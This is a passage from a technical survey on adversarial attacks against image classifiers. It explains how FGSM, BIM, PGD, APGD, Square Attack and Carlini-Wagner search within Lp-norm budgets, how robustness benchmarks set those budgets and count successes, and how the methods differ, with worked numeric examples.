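# Adversarial attacks under the same norm constraint: how far FGSM, PGD, Carlini-Wagner and related methods differ

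## What does it mean for two attacks to share a constraint?

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered, usually very slightly, so that a machine-learning model gets it wrong. In the early 2010s, Christian Szegedy and colleagues found that small changes to the pixels of a correctly classified photograph could make a neural network label it differently, even though the picture looked the same to a person. Researchers have since written many algorithms, called attacks, to find such changes. *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024) tested 20 of them in 102 implementations.

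Nearly all of these attacks limit the size of the change to the input, and papers tend to state the limit in a single line, such as "L-infinity, ε = 8/255". That line leaves a good deal unspecified, so two attacks that share it may not be solving the same problem.

### Images, classifiers and losses

To a classifier, an image is a list of numbers. A picture from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten categories, has 32 × 32 pixels, each with a red, a green and a blue value, which makes 3,072 numbers. Image files usually store each number in 8 bits, as one of 256 levels, and researchers rescale the levels to run from 0 to 1. Adjacent levels are then 1/255 apart, which is why so many limits in this field are written as fractions with a denominator of 255.

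Write x for the image, d for the count of its numbers and y for its correct label. The classifier computes one score per class, the logit z_c, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities:

p_c = exp(z_c) / Σₖ exp(z_k)

The classifier predicts the class with the highest probability. Its cross-entropy loss is L(x, y) = −log p_y, where p_y is the probability it assigns to the correct class. The loss is zero when p_y is 1 and about 0.69 when p_y is 0.5, and it grows without limit as p_y approaches zero.

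Training lowers the loss by adjusting the network's weights, while an attack keeps the weights fixed and adjusts the image to raise the loss. The main tool is the input gradient, ∇ₓL, a list of d numbers giving the rate at which the loss rises as each pixel value rises. Backpropagation computes this gradient, just as it computes the gradients used in training.

The perturbation δ is the change an attack makes to an image x, so the attacked image is x + δ. *On the Suitability of Lp-norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples* (Sharif, Bauer and Reiter, 2018) sets three conditions for an adversarial example: the classifier labels x correctly, it labels x + δ incorrectly, and the distance between x and x + δ is at most some threshold ε, which is the constraint.

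### Four ways to measure a change

The usual distances come from one family, the Lp norms. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, write the general form as

‖δ‖ₚ = (Σᵢ |δᵢ|ᵖ)^(1/p)

The Lp norm is the sum of the absolute changes when p = 1 and the Euclidean length when p = 2. As p grows, the largest change increasingly determines the norm, and the L-infinity norm is the largest single change, max |δᵢ|. L0, which is not strictly a norm, counts the entries that differ from zero. Papers differ in what they count as an entry. Carlini and Wagner count a colour pixel once however many of its three values change, while Sharif and colleagues count each changed value, up to 3,072 for a CIFAR-10 image.

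All perturbations whose norm is at most the budget ε form a ball of radius ε around the image. The L-infinity ball is a cube, the L2 ball is round, and the L1 ball is a diamond with its corners on the axes.

Whichever norm defines the ball, the attacked image must also be a valid image, so each value of x + δ has to stay between 0 and 1. A black pixel, for example, can only get lighter. An attack can therefore search only the part of the ball where every value stays in this range, and the shape of that part differs from image to image.

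Two attacks can obey the same constraint and still differ greatly in success because they enforce it differently. Shirian, Vadaei and Hemmat (2026), in *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?*, gave several L1 attacks an extra cap on the change to any single value. Enforcing the cap at every step of the search kept up to 88 percentage points more of the attacks' success than trimming the finished perturbation to fit.

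### The customary budgets

The usual L-infinity budget for MNIST, a set of 28 × 28 greyscale images of handwritten digits, is 0.3. A public competition to break a defended MNIST model used the same limit (Sharma and Chen, 2017, *Attacking the Madry Defense Model with L1-based Adversarial Examples*). For larger images, the reference point is RobustBench, a public leaderboard of models trained to resist attack. Its budgets are 8/255 in L-infinity and 0.5 in L2 for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and 4/255 in L-infinity for ImageNet, a collection of larger photographs in 1,000 categories (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020, *RobustBench*).

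*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) surveyed the whole leaderboard in July 2026 and found four norm-bounded tracks with 186 models, all still at the original budgets. There is no L2 track for CIFAR-100, although the founding paper set a budget for one, and no track for MNIST. The table gives Bunzel's model counts and mean robust accuracies, the share of test images that the models still classify correctly under attack. The last column is a calculation of the largest L2 norm that each budget permits.

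| Dataset | Values per image | Budget | Models | Mean robust accuracy | Greatest possible L2 norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 784 | L-infinity 0.3 | no track | – | 8.40 |
| CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | L-infinity 8/255 | 98 | 53.44% | 1.74 |
| CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | L2 0.5 | 20 | 76.36% | 0.50 |
| CIFAR-100 | 3,072 | L-infinity 8/255 | 38 | 32.12% | 1.74 |
| ImageNet (224 × 224) | 150,528 | L-infinity 4/255 | 30 | 46.69% | 6.09 |

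The most robust CIFAR-10 model under the L-infinity budget keeps 75.28% of test images right, against 93.6% without an attack.

Budgets must also be in the same units to be comparable, and older papers vary in the units they use. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) used ε = 0.1 on CIFAR-10 images that had been rescaled to a standard deviation of about 0.5. That ε is not 0.1 of the pixel range, so it has to be converted before it can be compared with 8/255.

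### Why "the same ε" means nothing across norms

If each of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image changes by the full 8/255, the perturbation has an L-infinity norm of 8/255, or about 0.031. Its L2 norm is √3,072 × 8/255 = 1.74, more than three times the usual L2 budget of 0.5. Its L1 norm is 3,072 × 8/255, or about 96.

An L2 budget of 0.5 spread evenly over the image's 3072 values changes each by 0.5/√3072 = 0.009, or about 2.3/255. If an attack spends the whole budget on one value, that value moves by 0.5, which is half the range from black to full brightness and about sixteen times the L-infinity limit of 8/255. Neither ball therefore contains the other. When an attack changes values by equal amounts, the L2 budget allows a larger change to each than the L-infinity limit does if it alters fewer than about 254 values, and a smaller change if it alters more.

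The same ε constrains an attack very differently in the two norms. An L-infinity budget of 0.5 is enough to turn any image uniform grey, since no pixel value is more than 0.5 from the middle of the range, but an L2 budget of 0.5 is far too small for that.

The damage to the classifier also scales differently. If the loss is close to linear near x, with gradient g, the largest increase in loss inside the L-infinity ball is ε‖g‖₁, which the attack reaches by moving every value by ε in the direction of its gradient's sign. Inside the L2 ball the largest increase is ε‖g‖₂, reached by moving along g itself. When all d entries of g have the same size m, these increases are εmd and εm√d, so at equal ε the L-infinity attack raises the loss √d times as much, a factor of 55 on CIFAR-10. Goodfellow and colleagues based their explanation of adversarial examples on the L-infinity case, where the norm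 of a perturbation does not grow with the number of dimensions but its effect on a linear model can grow in proportion to that number.

At the usual budgets, which constraint permits more harm depends on the model. In this linear approximation, the L-infinity constraint permits more harm when ‖g‖₁ is more than 16 times ‖g‖₂, and this ratio can be anywhere from 1 to 55. Bunzel calls L2 at 0.5 the weaker threat, and the mean robust accuracies in the table are consistent with that, though they come from different sets of models.

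Anyone comparing attacks across norms has to decide which budgets count as equivalent. Duhme, Eilers and Jiang (2026), in *Exploring Sparsity and Smoothness of Arbitrary Lp Norms in Adversarial Attacks*, complain that researchers often pick ε arbitrarily and justify it by looking at a few pictures. They instead tuned a separate ε for every norm, model and dataset, so that each attack cut accuracy to one third of its normal level. This lets the perturbation sizes vary and suits a study of norms, but it can't show how much two attacks differ in harm, because it sets the harm equal in advance. That comparison requires constraint-matched attacks, which use the same norm, budget, images and model.

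### Two problems with one constraint

Even inside a single norm, attacks do not all try to solve the same problem. A fixed-budget attack takes ε as given and looks for the most harmful point within it:

maximise L(x + δ, y) subject to ‖δ‖ₚ ≤ ε and x + δ ∈ [0, 1]ᵈ

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which takes one step along the sign of the gradient, belongs here, and so does projected gradient descent (PGD), which takes many. A minimum-norm attack looks for the nearest mistake:

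minimise ‖δ‖ₚ subject to argmax_c z_c(x + δ) ≠ y and x + δ ∈ [0, 1]ᵈ

The Carlini-Wagner attack and DeepFool solve the second problem, which contains no ε. To evaluate such an attack under a budget, one can run it and count it as successful on every image where its perturbation is no larger than ε. Cinà and colleagues do this for ranges of ε, which gives a curve of accuracy against budget from a single run.

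Even if both kinds of attack worked perfectly, they would return different adversarial examples. If the nearest misclassified input lies at an L2 distance of 0.2 and the budget is 0.5, the minimum-norm attack returns that input, while the fixed-budget attack returns the input with the highest loss within the budget.

Two attacks under the same constraint might also differ in whether they succeed, because the loss is only a proxy for the error. Suppose that at one point in the ball, the classifier gives the correct class a probability of 0.40 and two wrong classes 0.30 each. The classifier is still right, with a cross-entropy loss of 0.92. At another point, it gives the correct class 0.45 and a single wrong class 0.55. The classifier is now wrong, but the loss is lower, at 0.80. An attack that maximises only cross-entropy would choose the first point over the second and fail. This is one reason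 some attacks instead maximise a margin loss, which measures the gap between the correct class's logit and the highest other logit.

### What the attacker wants and what the attacker sees

The formulas above describe untargeted attacks, which succeed if the model outputs any wrong label. A targeted attack must produce a particular wrong label, such as "dog" for an image of a cat. Targeted attacks are harder, by an amount that depends on the target, so Carlini and Wagner reported separate results for each attack on a random target class, the easiest class and the hardest class. RobustBench scores models on untargeted errors. If an untargeted attack outperforms a targeted one at the same ε, the easier task may explain the entire difference.

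Attacks can also differ in their access to the model. A white-box attacker knows the whole network and can compute input gradients, while a black-box attacker can only submit images and read the output. If the output includes scores or probabilities, the attacker can estimate the gradient of the loss by comparing the outputs for slightly different images. If the output is only a label, most queries reveal only that the label has not changed. A black-box attacker may also train a substitute model, attack it, and hope that the resulting images also fool the original model.

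A white-box attacker can do everything a black-box attacker can, so under the same constraint a model should never look more robust to white-box attacks than to black-box ones. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) calls the opposite result "hardness inversion" and takes it as a sign that the white-box attack's search got stuck.

### Counting successes

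Attack success rate is the share of tested inputs on which an attack causes an error within the budget, but papers differ in which inputs they count. Cinà and colleagues count all of them, so an image the model already misclassifies is a success with zero perturbation, and robust accuracy equals one minus the success rate. Shirian and colleagues count only images that the model classified correctly before the attack.

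Suppose a model classifies 900 of 1,000 images correctly, and an attack then causes it to misclassify 450 of those 900. The attack's success rate is 55% if we count every misclassified image out of the full 1,000, but 50% if we count only the 900 images the model originally got right. Robust accuracy is 45% in both cases, so it is the safer number to compare across papers.

An attack gives only an upper bound on robust accuracy, which is the share of images for which no perturbation in the ball causes an error. Computing robust accuracy exactly is NP-hard even for networks with a single layer, as Croce and colleagues note. When an attack fails on an image, another perturbation in the ball may still cause an error, so a weak attack gives a loose bound. If two attacks with the same constraint report 60% and 50% on the same model, the results are consistent, and the second attack was better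 at finding perturbations that cause errors.

### Norms as a stand-in for "looks unchanged"

Researchers chose these norms based on properties of images, not because attackers care about norms. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that an 8-bit image discards everything finer than 1/255, so no sensible classifier should react when every value changes by less than that. The L-infinity norm expresses this condition exactly. But the argument only covers changes smaller than 1/255, and the customary budget is 8/255. That budget rests on the looser idea that the true label should stay the same for every image in the ball, which is how Croce and colleagues describe the choice of thresholds.

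The norm is a poor measure of visibility in both directions, since a small perturbation can be easy to see and a large one hard to notice. Shifting a photograph by one pixel is barely noticeable, but Gilmer and colleagues point out that for most images it is a large perturbation in any Lp norm. Sharif and colleagues describe two slightly rotated and shifted CIFAR-10 images that still look like the originals but differ from them by at least 15.83 in L2 distance and at least 0.87 in L-infinity distance. Both distances are about thirty times the usual budgets.

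To test the other direction, the researchers recruited 399 people online to label images. One group saw originals, another saw ordinary adversarial examples, and a third saw images at about the same distance from the originals, but designed to mislead people as well as the network. On MNIST digits with 4% to 5% of the pixels changed, people were right 97% of the time on the ordinary adversarial examples and 3% on the images designed to mislead them. On CIFAR-10, the figures were 89% and 57% at an L2 distance of 6, and 79% and 36% at an L-infinity distance of 0.1.

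So a small norm does not guarantee that an image still looks like the same thing. But the CIFAR-10 distances in that study are twelve times the usual L2 budget and three times the usual L-infinity budget. Sharif and colleagues concede that it may be impossible to fool people at lower thresholds.

Gilmer and colleagues raised a more basic objection, that they had looked for a real system whose attacker would need an indistinguishable perturbation and found no compelling example. Someone who wants a self-driving car to miss a stop sign, for instance, can knock the sign over. Outside images, a small norm no longer stands in for an indistinguishable change. Sheatsley, Hoak and colleagues (2021), in *On the Robustness of Domain Constraints*, studied network-traffic and phishing data, where fields depend on one another, and found that up to 82% of the adversarial examples from standard attacks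 broke rules that valid data must follow.

*Perceptual Adversarial Robustness* (Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi, 2020) replaces the Lp norm with a bound on LPIPS, a learned distance that compares the internal activations two images produce in a neural network and tracks human judgements of similarity fairly well. Croce and colleagues accept much of the criticism of Lp norms, but defend robustness to small Lp perturbations as necessary though not sufficient. A norm bound still works well for comparing attacks, because that only requires a rule that every attack can obey and anyone can check.

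The shared bound, though, determines very little about what an attack will do inside the ball. Shirian and colleagues found that when they forbade large changes to single values, L1 attacks on ordinary models kept a median 97% of their success under the same total budget, while the largest single change fell by a median of 80%. The same ball therefore contained both kinds of perturbation. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, ran PGD on the same image many times from random starting points in one L-infinity ball. The runs ended at similar losses but in very different places, with perturbations at nearly right angles to each other, even though the algorithm, model and bound were the same. The bound fixes where an attack may search, but it leaves open how much FGSM, PGD, Carlini-Wagner and the rest differ in what they find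 there.

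## How do FGSM, PGD and later attacks search inside a fixed bound?

A fixed-budget attack has to find a point with a high loss in a space far too large to search exhaustively. Under an L-infinity budget, the ball around a CIFAR-10 image is a cube with 2^3,072 corners, a number with 925 digits. Attacks differ in how many points they try and how they choose them. FGSM moves directly to one corner. PGD usually tries between ten and a few hundred points, and Square Attack, which doesn't use gradients, may try ten thousand.

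### FGSM: one step to the edge

Goodfellow and colleagues derived the fast gradient sign method from the linear approximation used above to compare the L-infinity and L2 balls. For a small perturbation δ, with g the input gradient at the original image,

L(x + δ, y) ≈ L(x, y) + Σᵢ gᵢδᵢ

The first term on the right does not depend on δ, so the attack only has to maximise the sum. Inside the L-infinity ball, each δᵢ can take any value from −ε to ε, whatever the other entries do. The largest possible value of gᵢδᵢ is therefore ε|gᵢ|, which the attack reaches with δᵢ = ε when gᵢ is positive and δᵢ = −ε when gᵢ is negative. In one line,

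δ = ε · sign(g)

Inside the L2 ball the entries share a budget, since a larger change to one pixel value leaves less for the rest. By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality the sum is at most ‖g‖₂‖δ‖₂, and hence at most ε‖g‖₂. It reaches this limit only when δ points in the same direction as g, so the best step is

δ = ε · g / ‖g‖₂

The survey *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018) lists this version as "Fast Gradient L2". It also lists a "Fast Gradient L-infinity" method, which differs from FGSM in dividing the gradient by its largest absolute entry instead of taking signs.

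Suppose an image has two pixels, both at 0.5, with a loss gradient of (4, 3) and an L-infinity budget of 0.1. FGSM changes the pixels by (0.1, 0.1), and the linear formula predicts a rise in loss of 0.7. Fast Gradient L-infinity changes them by (0.1, 0.075), for a predicted rise of 0.625. Under an L2 budget of 0.1, the best step is (0.08, 0.06), for a predicted rise of 0.5.

FGSM therefore changes nearly every value by exactly ε. At ε = 8/255, each of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image goes up or down by eight brightness levels, except that values where the gradient is exactly zero don't change and values close to black or full brightness may not be able to move the full eight levels. *Feature Squeezing* (2017) describes FGSM as assuming the same attack strength in every dimension. The attack uses only the signs of the gradient. Random signs would give a perturbation of the same size, but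 Goodfellow and colleagues point out that the expected value of the sum would be zero. The L2 version keeps the gradient's proportions, so it changes some values a lot and others hardly at all.

FGSM starts at the original image, takes a single step of the largest size the bound allows, and stops without checking whether the classifier is now wrong. This requires only one gradient computation. The main choice left open is the loss, and Goodfellow and colleagues used the model's training loss.

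### Where one step goes wrong

For logistic regression, which classifies an image using a single weighted sum of its pixels, FGSM finds the most damaging perturbation in the L-infinity ball. For a neural network, FGSM only approximates that perturbation, because the gradient changes between the original image and the perturbed one.

To see how this can mislead the attack, suppose the loss in the two-pixel example rises by

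4a + 3b − 50ab

where a and b are the changes to the two pixels. The gradient is (4 − 50b, 3 − 50a), which is still (4, 3) at the original image, so FGSM still goes to (0.1, 0.1). But the loss there has risen by only 0.2, because the two changes work against each other. At another corner of the same square, (0.1, −0.1), it would have risen by 0.6.

Real networks bend in this way too. Many are piecewise linear, meaning that they divide the space of images into regions and behave linearly within each one. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) found that an image and its FGSM counterpart lie in different regions, and that the FGSM direction tends to cross more regions than a random direction does. The paper argues that this refutes Goodfellow and colleagues' linear explanation of adversarial examples. This finding is less damaging to FGSM as an attack, which only needs most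 of the gradient's signs to stay right over a distance of ε, but it is a good reason to take shorter steps and recompute the gradient. On the CIFAR-10 images that Mądry and colleagues plotted, the loss sometimes rose faster at first in the FGSM direction, but near the edge of the ball the multi-step attack always had the higher loss.

### BIM: the same step, repeated

*Adversarial examples in the physical world* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio, 2016) introduced the basic iterative method (BIM), which applies FGSM repeatedly with a small step size. After each step, it clips every pixel value so the image stays within ε of the original and inside the valid pixel range, then recomputes the gradient for the next step.

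"Adversarial Examples in the Physical World" changes each pixel value by 1 per step on the 0-to-255 scale and runs min(ε + 4, 1.25ε) steps, which is 10 steps for a budget of 8 and 20 for a budget of 16. This number is a rule of thumb, meant to let the image reach the edge of the ball without using too much computation.

If the gradient for a value keeps its sign throughout, that value ends ε away from where it started, as in FGSM. If the sign flips, the value turns back and can end anywhere within that distance. Kurakin and colleagues describe BIM's perturbations as much finer, leaving the picture recognisable even at budgets where FGSM's noise obscures it. BIM starts from the original image and moves in steps of one brightness level, so each value changes by a whole number of levels.

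"Adversarial examples in the physical world" also tests a different loss in the same loop. Its "least-likely class" variant raises the probability of the class to which the model assigns the lowest probability for the original image. The aim was to produce more interesting mistakes on ImageNet, where an untargeted attack may only make the model confuse one breed of sled dog with another. The variant obeys the same bound, but it is a targeted attack.

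Repeating the step does not always help. In the two-pixel example, BIM with a step size of 0.05 first moves to (0.05, 0.05), where the loss is 0.225 above its starting value, and then to (0.1, 0.1), where it is 0.2 above. The gradient there is (−1, −2), so the next step leads back to (0.05, 0.05). The attack alternates between these two points forever and never gets near the best corner.

### PGD: random starts and projection

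Projected gradient descent is a general method for optimising a function inside a constrained region. The attack of that name climbs the loss, so "descent" is a slight misnomer. In the form that Mądry and colleagues made standard, it differs from BIM mainly in where it starts:

1. Pick a random starting point in the ball. For L-infinity, this means adding a random number between −ε and ε to each value.
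2. Compute the gradient g of the loss at the current point.
3. Take a step of size α, which is α · sign(g) for L-infinity and α · g/‖g‖₂ for L2.
4. If the new point is outside the allowed region, project it back in.
5. Repeat from the second step a fixed number of times.
6. Optionally, restart from a new random point, and count the attack as successful if any run causes an error.

Projection replaces a point outside a region with the nearest point inside it. For the two common norms it takes one line each, as Liu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *SDM*, write it:

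L-infinity: δᵢ ← max(−ε, min(δᵢ, ε)) for each i

L2: δ ← δ · min(1, ε/‖δ‖₂)

The L-infinity projection trims only the entries that exceed the bound, while the L2 projection shrinks every entry by the same factor, which preserves the perturbation's direction.

Adversarial images must also stay within the valid pixel range. Under L-infinity, the perturbation bound and the pixel range both limit each value separately, and *Optimizing the Adversarial Perturbation with a Momentum-based Adaptive Matrix* (2025) notes that clipping to both is a true projection onto their overlap. Under L2, attacks commonly rescale the perturbation to fit the bound, then clip the image to the pixel range. Clipping only moves values towards the original image, so the result stays within the L2 bound but can be a smaller perturbation than the bound allows.

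The table shows PGD in the two-pixel example, with an L-infinity budget of 0.1, a step size of 0.05 and a random start at (0.08, −0.04).

| Point | Gradient there | After the step | After projection | Rise in loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.08, −0.04) | (6, −1) | (0.13, −0.09) | (0.10, −0.09) | from 0.36 to 0.58 |
| (0.10, −0.09) | (8.5, −2) | (0.15, −0.14) | (0.10, −0.10) | from 0.58 to 0.60 |

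Two steps take it to the best corner, where the loss rises three times as much as it did with FGSM. But a run from (−0.04, 0.06) ends at the opposite corner, (−0.10, 0.10), where the loss rises by only 0.40. No small step from there raises the loss further, so only a restart can help.

Under an L2 budget of 0.1, a first step of full length from the original image leads to (0.08, 0.06), where the loss has risen by 0.26 and the gradient is (1, −1). A second step of size 0.05 leads to about (0.115, 0.025). That point has length 0.118, over the budget, so the projection multiplies both entries by 0.1/0.118. This gives (0.098, 0.021), where the loss has risen by 0.35. An L-infinity projection of the same point would have reduced only the first entry, to 0.1.

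### How far PGD can travel

The bound does not set PGD's loss, starting point, step size, number of steps or number of restarts, and papers choose quite different values for them. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026) runs PGD for 20 steps of ε/4, a step size it calls consistent with common protocols, and the loss levels off before the last step. The final column of the table below multiplies step size by number of steps, which gives the farthest any one input value could travel.

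| Attack | Budget | Step size | Steps | Farthest travel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BIM, Kurakin and colleagues | 16/255 | 1/255 | 20 | 1.25ε |
| PGD on MNIST, Mądry and colleagues | 0.3 | 0.01 | 40 | 1.33ε |
| PGD for training on CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues | 8/255 | 2/255 | 7 | 1.75ε |
| PGD for testing on CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues | 8/255 | 2/255 | 20 | 5ε |
| PGD, *Geometry Is Not Robustness* | 0.1 and 0.2 | ε/4 | 20 | 5ε |
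| PGD, Liu and colleagues | 8/255 | 2/255 | 500 | 125ε |

The cube is 2ε wide, but seven-step PGD can move each value by at most 1.75ε. From a random start, about one value in eight would stop short of the edge even if its gradient never changed sign (ignoring the pixel range). This is partly why a seven-step PGD perturbation has more values strictly between −ε and ε than an FGSM perturbation does. With 20 steps, every value can reach the edge, and most of those that remain in between do so because their gradients changed sign.

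Mądry and colleagues found that the loss plateaus quickly as PGD takes more steps, and that 100,000 random starts around one image produced no outlier with a much higher loss. They conjectured that no attack relying only on gradients would find much better maxima than PGD does.

The starting point matters most when an attack takes only one step. *Quadratic Upper Bound for Boosting Robustness* (2026) describes several one-step attacks for adversarial training that keep FGSM's basic step but change the starting point or the step size. FGSM-PGI and FGSM-PGK start from the perturbation stored for each image during an earlier pass through the training data, while FGSM-SDI trains a second network to produce the starting point. ATAS adapts the step size to changes in the loss.

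### APGD: a step size that reacts

Taking the sign of the gradient affects the step size because, as *Optimizing the Adversarial Perturbation* explains, it divides each entry of the gradient by its own absolute value. An input value with a tiny gradient then moves as far as one with a huge gradient, and the steps do not get shorter as the attack approaches a maximum. With such steps, gradient ascent can fail to converge even on simple, well-behaved functions. The two-pixel BIM run, which gets stuck between two points, shows the same problem.

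Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, identify three weaknesses of ordinary PGD: its step size is fixed, and it does not account for the number of steps remaining or whether the loss is still rising. Their alternative, Auto-PGD (APGD), keeps the gradient step and the projection. According to *When Muon Optimizer Meets Adversarial Training* (2026), the step uses the sign of the gradient for L-infinity, the gradient divided by its length for L2, and only the entries with the largest gradients for L1.

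The first change is momentum, which carries part of the previous move into the next one. Let z be the point that an ordinary PGD step would reach from the current point x, after projection. APGD instead moves to

x_new = P(x + 0.75(z − x) + 0.25(x − x_previous))

where P is the projection.

The second change is the step size, which starts at 2ε, the full width of the L-infinity ball. The first step is therefore large enough to move any value to the edge of the ball, wherever it started. If the search begins at the original image, the first step produces exactly the FGSM example.

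APGD then decides at fixed checkpoints whether to halve the step size. In a run of 100 steps, the checkpoints come after steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99, so the early steps explore widely and the later ones refine. The attack halves the step size if either of two conditions holds:

- Fewer than 75% of the steps since the last checkpoint raised the loss.
- The attack did not halve the step size at the last checkpoint, and the highest loss found has not improved since then.

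The third change is that APGD stores the best point it has found. Whenever it halves the step size, it restarts from that point, and at the end it outputs the best point rather than the last. In the two-pixel example, this is enough to get the BIM run unstuck. The better of its two points is (0.05, 0.05). A half-size step of 0.025 leads from there to (0.075, 0.075), where the gradient is (0.25, −0.75). Its components now have different signs, and further steps of the same size lead to the best corner.

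Apart from the loss and any restarts, users of APGD set only the number of steps. This number affects the whole search because it determines when the checkpoints occur. A 1,000-step run holds its large step size for the first 220 steps, so its first 100 steps differ from a 100-step run. Croce and Hein found that longer runs raise the loss more slowly but reach a higher final loss.

They compared APGD with PGD plus momentum on MNIST and CIFAR-10 models trained to resist attack. They gave PGD 1,000 steps and tried seven step sizes, from 2ε to ε/100. Whatever the step size, PGD's loss tended to level off below APGD's. That counts against Mądry and colleagues' conjecture in its strictest form, since APGD also uses only gradients. But the practical gain is modest. Across 43 models, with cross-entropy as the loss, mean robust accuracy was 54.00% under APGD and 54.84% under the fixed-step version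 that most often did best.

Cinà and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about what matters from a much larger comparison of attacks. Nearly all the top-ranked attacks normalise the gradient, as FGSM and PGD do, and none of the first-place attacks uses a fixed step size. Only a few of the best attacks use momentum. Cinà and colleagues also note that many implementations return the last point of the search even when an earlier one was better.

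The best way to shrink the steps is still an open question. In *A Unified Perspective on Adversarial Membership Manipulation in Vision Models*, Gao, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found APGD's halving rule less effective than a smooth schedule, in which the step size at step k of N is α₀(1 + cos(πk/N))/2 and falls gradually from α₀ towards zero. However, their attack raises the model's confidence in the correct label to make an image look like part of the training data, so the result may not carry over to attacks that cause errors.

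Restarts also take computing time that could go to more steps. Cinà and colleagues limited each attack to 2,000 forward and backward passes through the model. One library runs APGD from five random starts by default, while the original code uses one. Under an L1 bound on CIFAR-10, the five-start version scored about 26% on their measure of closeness to the best known results, against 90.9% for the original. They attribute the gap to the extra starts, which used up the passes before the attack could try smaller perturbation bounds.

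### The loss can stall the search

All the gradient attacks above depend on the loss having a usable slope. The gradient of cross-entropy is

∇ₓL = −(1 − p_y)∇ₓz_y + Σ_{c≠y} p_c∇ₓz_c

If the model is extremely confident in the correct class, p_y is close to 1 and every other p_c is close to 0, so both terms are close to 0. A computer may round the result to exactly zero. Because the sign of zero is zero, the attack step then leaves the input unchanged.

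Croce and Hein demonstrated this on a CIFAR-10 model whose gradients were zero for almost every pixel value, which made 100-step PGD ineffective. When they divided the model's logits by a constant, its predictions stayed the same but its probabilities became less extreme, and the same attack became much more effective. They propose a margin loss divided by another difference between logits, so that scaling the logits has no effect.

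An attack can also change its loss during the search. SDM, proposed by Liu and colleagues, uses the same L-infinity step and projection as PGD but divides a 100-step run into two cycles, each with five stages of ten steps. The first stage of each cycle lowers the probability of the correct class. The other four use a loss that raises the most likely wrong class relative to the other classes. Every stage starts where the previous one ended. This design is meant to avoid points where cross-entropy is high but the classifier is still correct. Liu and colleagues report that in 1.5% to 3% of cases, PGD ended at such a point while another attack succeeded.

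### Square Attack: guessing without gradients

*Square Attack* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2019) uses the scores that the model gives to each class instead of the gradient, so it works on black-box models and on networks whose gradients vanish or are misleading. Along with APGD, it is part of AutoAttack, the standard ensemble for testing robust models.

The attack is a random search. It proposes a change to part of the image and queries the model for its scores. It keeps the change if the margin between the correct class and the highest-scoring other class shrinks, and discards it otherwise. The loop ends when the model makes an error or the queries run out.

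Under an L-infinity bound, the attack starts with vertical stripes one pixel wide, randomly raising or lowering each colour channel in each stripe by ε. It then proposes square patches at random positions. Within each patch, it randomly chooses one sign per colour channel and sets all of that channel's values to ε above or below the original. The search therefore moves between corners of the cube, except where values reach the limit of the pixel range, and uses nearly the whole budget at every step.

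The patches shrink on a fixed schedule. By default, the first ones each cover 5% of the image, or a square about 50 pixels wide on a 224×224 image. In a run of 10,000 queries, the attack halves this area eight times, ending with patches about 3 pixels wide. The starting area is the main setting left for the user to choose, and its role is similar to that of the initial step size in APGD.

The square shape suits convolutional networks, whose first layer slides small square filters across the image. A patch affects a filter most when it covers the filter's whole window. If an attack may change 16 pixels, a 4 × 4 patch covers four complete 3 × 3 windows, while a 2 × 8 patch covers none. Andriushchenko and colleagues prove that, for a given area, a square or near-square patch covers the most windows.

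They also tested these choices on 1,000 ImageNet images, using an ordinary ResNet-50 network and a perturbation budget of 0.05. Every variant in the table eventually fooled the network on nearly all the images, so the variants differed only in how many queries they needed.

| Shape of each change | Signs | Start | Mean queries | Median queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square | one per colour channel | stripes | 73 | 11 |
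| Square | one per colour channel | random | 91 | 26 |
| Rectangle | one per colour channel | stripes | 93 | 16 |
| Square | independent for each value | stripes | 153 | 15 |
| Scattered pixels | independent for each value | stripes | 401 | 48 |

On another network, VGG-16, the median was a single query, so the random stripes alone caused an error for at least half the images.

An L2 bound needs a different search because all regions of the image share one perturbation budget. The L2 version starts from a 5 × 5 grid of tiles and keeps the perturbation's L2 norm at ε. At each step it picks two square windows, erases the perturbation in one and uses the freed budget in the other. It also reuses any budget lost when the previous image was clipped to the valid pixel range. The resulting changes are strong around a few centres and fade with distance.

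Under L-infinity, Square Attack and FGSM both change nearly every value by exactly ε. FGSM takes the sign of each change from the gradient, while Square Attack leaves stripes and blocks of uniform colour change. Square Attack stops at the first error, so its image may be only just misclassified, whereas PGD, as Mądry and colleagues run it, completes all its steps and keeps raising the loss after the classifier is already wrong.

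## How does Carlini-Wagner work, and how is it put under a fixed bound?

Carlini-Wagner is a minimum-norm attack, so it takes no budget ε, and the size of its perturbation is known only when the search ends. To compare it with PGD at 8/255, researchers have to change either the attack or how they count its successes. They do this in several ways and tend to call every result "CW".

Carlini and Wagner built the attack to test defensive distillation, a defence that trains a network on the output probabilities of another network of the same size. The defence's inventors had reported that it cut the success of existing attacks from 95% to 0.5%, but the new attacks succeeded on every image. The attack has L0, L2 and L-infinity versions, and "Carlini-Wagner" alone usually means the L2 one.

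### From a constraint to a penalty

The original attack is targeted. It minimises ‖δ‖₂ while requiring that the classifier output the target class t and that every pixel value stay between 0 and 1. The label condition is the hard part because an image either has the label t or it doesn't, which leaves gradient descent no slope to follow.

Szegedy and colleagues had already met this problem, and they minimised a weighted sum of the squared L2 norm and the cross-entropy loss instead. Carlini and Wagner kept the weighted sum but changed the loss, the optimiser and the handling of pixel limits:

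minimise ‖δ‖₂² + c · f(x + δ)

f(x′) = max( max_{i≠t} z_i(x′) − z_t(x′), −κ )

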